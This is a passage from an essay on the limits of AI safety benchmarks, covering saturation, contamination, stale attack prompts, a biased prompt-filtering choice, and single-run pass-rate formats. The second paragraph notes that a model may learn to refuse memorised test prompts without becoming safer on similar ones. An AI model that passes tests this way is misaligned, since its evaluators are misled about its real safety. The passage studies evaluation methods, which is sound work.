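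Of the four causes, borrowing best explains why so many non-text tests miss the harms specific to their medium. It can't explain why text had more tests to begin with, but it means that adding more non-text tests would not necessarily improve coverage.

### Why copying text benchmarks is not enough

Text benchmarks also have serious faults, including saturation. In Stanford's results, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, so the test can't measure further improvement in either model or show which is safer.

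Contamination is a related risk. Public prompts can end up in a model's training data, and the model may learn to refuse them without becoming safer on similar ones. Secret prompts reduce this risk only while they stay secret. Attack prompts also become less useful over time. In the vision-language part of the January report, GPT-5.2 had a safe rate of 92.1% on standard tests and 97.2% on tests designed to defeat its safeguards. Ma and colleagues treat this as a sign of exceptional robustness. It may also mean that the developer had already dealt with the attacks, which came from ready-made collections, some dating from 2023.

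To avoid saturation, they used a Qwen model to remove the easy prompts from three of the text benchmarks before sampling from them. This presumably left prompts that the model handled badly. Qwen3-VL, from the same family, probably shares some of its weaknesses, so the selection may have made Qwen3-VL look worse than its competitors. One of the three benchmarks was BBQ, which measures social bias, and the report describes Qwen3-VL's handling of social bias as a collapse. Filtering with a mixed group of models would have been fairer.

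*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) criticizes the format itself, arguing that no regulator would accept a product safety test run once, in one setting, and reduced to a single pass rate. Most benchmarks for text and for other media fit that description. They also tend to examine outputs in isolation. In a summary of the 2023 review, Google DeepMind (2023) reported that 85.6% of evaluations tested what a system can do, 9.1% tested how people interact with it, and 5.3% tested its effects on society. Developers don't always fill these gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 developer reports and found that between 50% and 92% did not evaluate a given type of social impact, depending on the type.

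*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws lessons from transport, aerospace and drug development. It calls for measures that apply to real-world performance, repeated refinement of those measures, and institutions to run the tests. The public leaderboards and secret test sets used for text are a partial model for those institutions. Text benchmarks are much less helpful for measuring real-world performance, especially in 3D, because a judge of text reads the same words as the user would, while a judge of 3D shapes sees pictures of an object that no one has made yet.
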